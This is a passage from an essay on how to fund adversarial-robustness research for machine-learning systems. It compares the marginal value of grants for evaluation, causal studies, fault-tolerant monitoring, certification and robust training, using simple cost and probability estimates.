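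The usual reply is that robustness research is partly a public good. Once a researcher publishes a better test, even developers who paid nothing can use it, so each has an incentive to let others pay. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argues that some research will stay underfunded because companies have no commercial reason to do or publish it, and asks federal agencies to fund work on robustness and reliability. AI Forge expects its projects to use permissive open-source licences, which makes the results available to everyone.

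Each of the two arguments is right about a different kind of work. A company will pay to build a filter for its own chatbot. It has much less reason to pay an outsider to show that the filter doesn't work, or to publish the result where competitors and customers can read it. Even a large company may want public money for work that benefits others. Intel, for example, was the prime contractor for a four-year, multimillion-dollar GARD project with Georgia Tech.

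The public-good argument explains why companies might spend too little on useful research, but not which research is useful. Making a defence freely available doesn't make it more valuable if it fails as soon as someone attacks it properly.

### The next million dollars

A funder should care about the difference a grant makes, not the total value of the work it supports. If a result would be worth V, and the grant raises the chance of getting it in time from p₀ to p₁, the grant is worth

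(p₁ − p₀) × V.

Raising the chance of success from 10% to 30% is worth twice as much as raising it from 80% to 90%, if success is equally valuable in both cases. Companies' own spending raises the starting chance, p₀, so it lowers the value of a grant for the same work. A grant also does little if progress is limited by something money can't buy.

| Use | Main bottleneck | Would a million dollars relieve it? |
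|---|---|---|
| Better evaluation | Skilled work with little academic reward, and access to real systems | Largely, if a company or agency provides access |
| Explaining the causes | A way to change one possible cause without changing others | Partly, by paying for researchers' time |
| Systems that tolerate failure | Access to leading models and the safeguards around them | Partly |
| Certification | Computation that grows very fast with the size of the problem | Hardly, except for work on making certifiers reliable |
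| Robust training | Diminishing returns to data and computation | Hardly, unless someone has a better method |

Independent evaluation looks like the best use of more money. Researchers rarely attack other people's defences, partly because rebuilding them takes so long. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year with overheads and can rebuild and attack one defence a month, a million dollars pays for 60 evaluations, nearly three times as many as in the two best-known studies combined. AI agents may lower the cost. Evaluations of language models also lack a definition of a harmful answer, which hiring more staff will not supply.

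The money could instead pay for the missing test of whether laboratory scores predict losses to criminals. Suppose 2% of the pages approved by a phishing detector with low robust accuracy are phishing, and a more robust version halves that rate. Analysts would have to check about 2,300 approved pages from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At two minutes a page, that is about 150 hours of work. If the rates were 0.02% and 0.01%, they would need about 235,000 pages from each, or nearly eight years of one person's working time. A million dollars could cover either study, but only if a company were willing to run both detectors on real traffic.

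Small grants are enough to study the causes of adversarial examples. A million dollars would support three groups for three years at the size of the awards to Wagner and Kolter. Many of the experiments use small networks and little computation. Training standard networks on more data with clean labels, for example, needs no new method. Testing the superposition explanation is riskier, because it requires a way to control superposition in a real network, and researchers funded to look for one may not find it.

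The case for fault-tolerant systems depends on whether their safeguards fail together. If two monitors each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, both will miss only 0.25%. If the second misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, both will miss 3%, which is twelve times as many. Measuring this overlap would be valuable and need not be expensive, but outsiders must have access to the complete system. AI Forge offers its teams cloud access to leading models, which helps. Developers have strong reasons to do this work themselves, so a grant is worth most when it pays for tests they would not publish.

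Spending more on computing time would do little for certification. Each extra hidden unit can double the number of cases to check, so doubling the computing time may let a verification tool handle only one more unit. A million dollars is also less than 2% of what DARPA budgeted for Assured Autonomy over three years. Engineering is a better use of the money. Programmers could extend Tobler and colleagues' certifier from simple networks to the ones people use, and coding agents like the one that helped build Vibecheck may make this quite cheap.

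Robust training offers the least for a funder who simply buys computation. By the figures of Bartoldson and colleagues, one leading chip of 2024 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, a million dollars would buy 57 years of one chip's time, or roughly 760 times the 10²¹ operations behind their CIFAR-10 record. On the curve that Debenedetti and colleagues fitted, this would multiply robust accuracy by

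760^0.01 ≈ 1.07,

raising 73.7% to about 79%. The curve is a loose fit and the extrapolation is long, so the real result could be quite different. A funder might still pay for such a run as an experiment, since a much larger gain would show that the scaling laws are too pessimistic.
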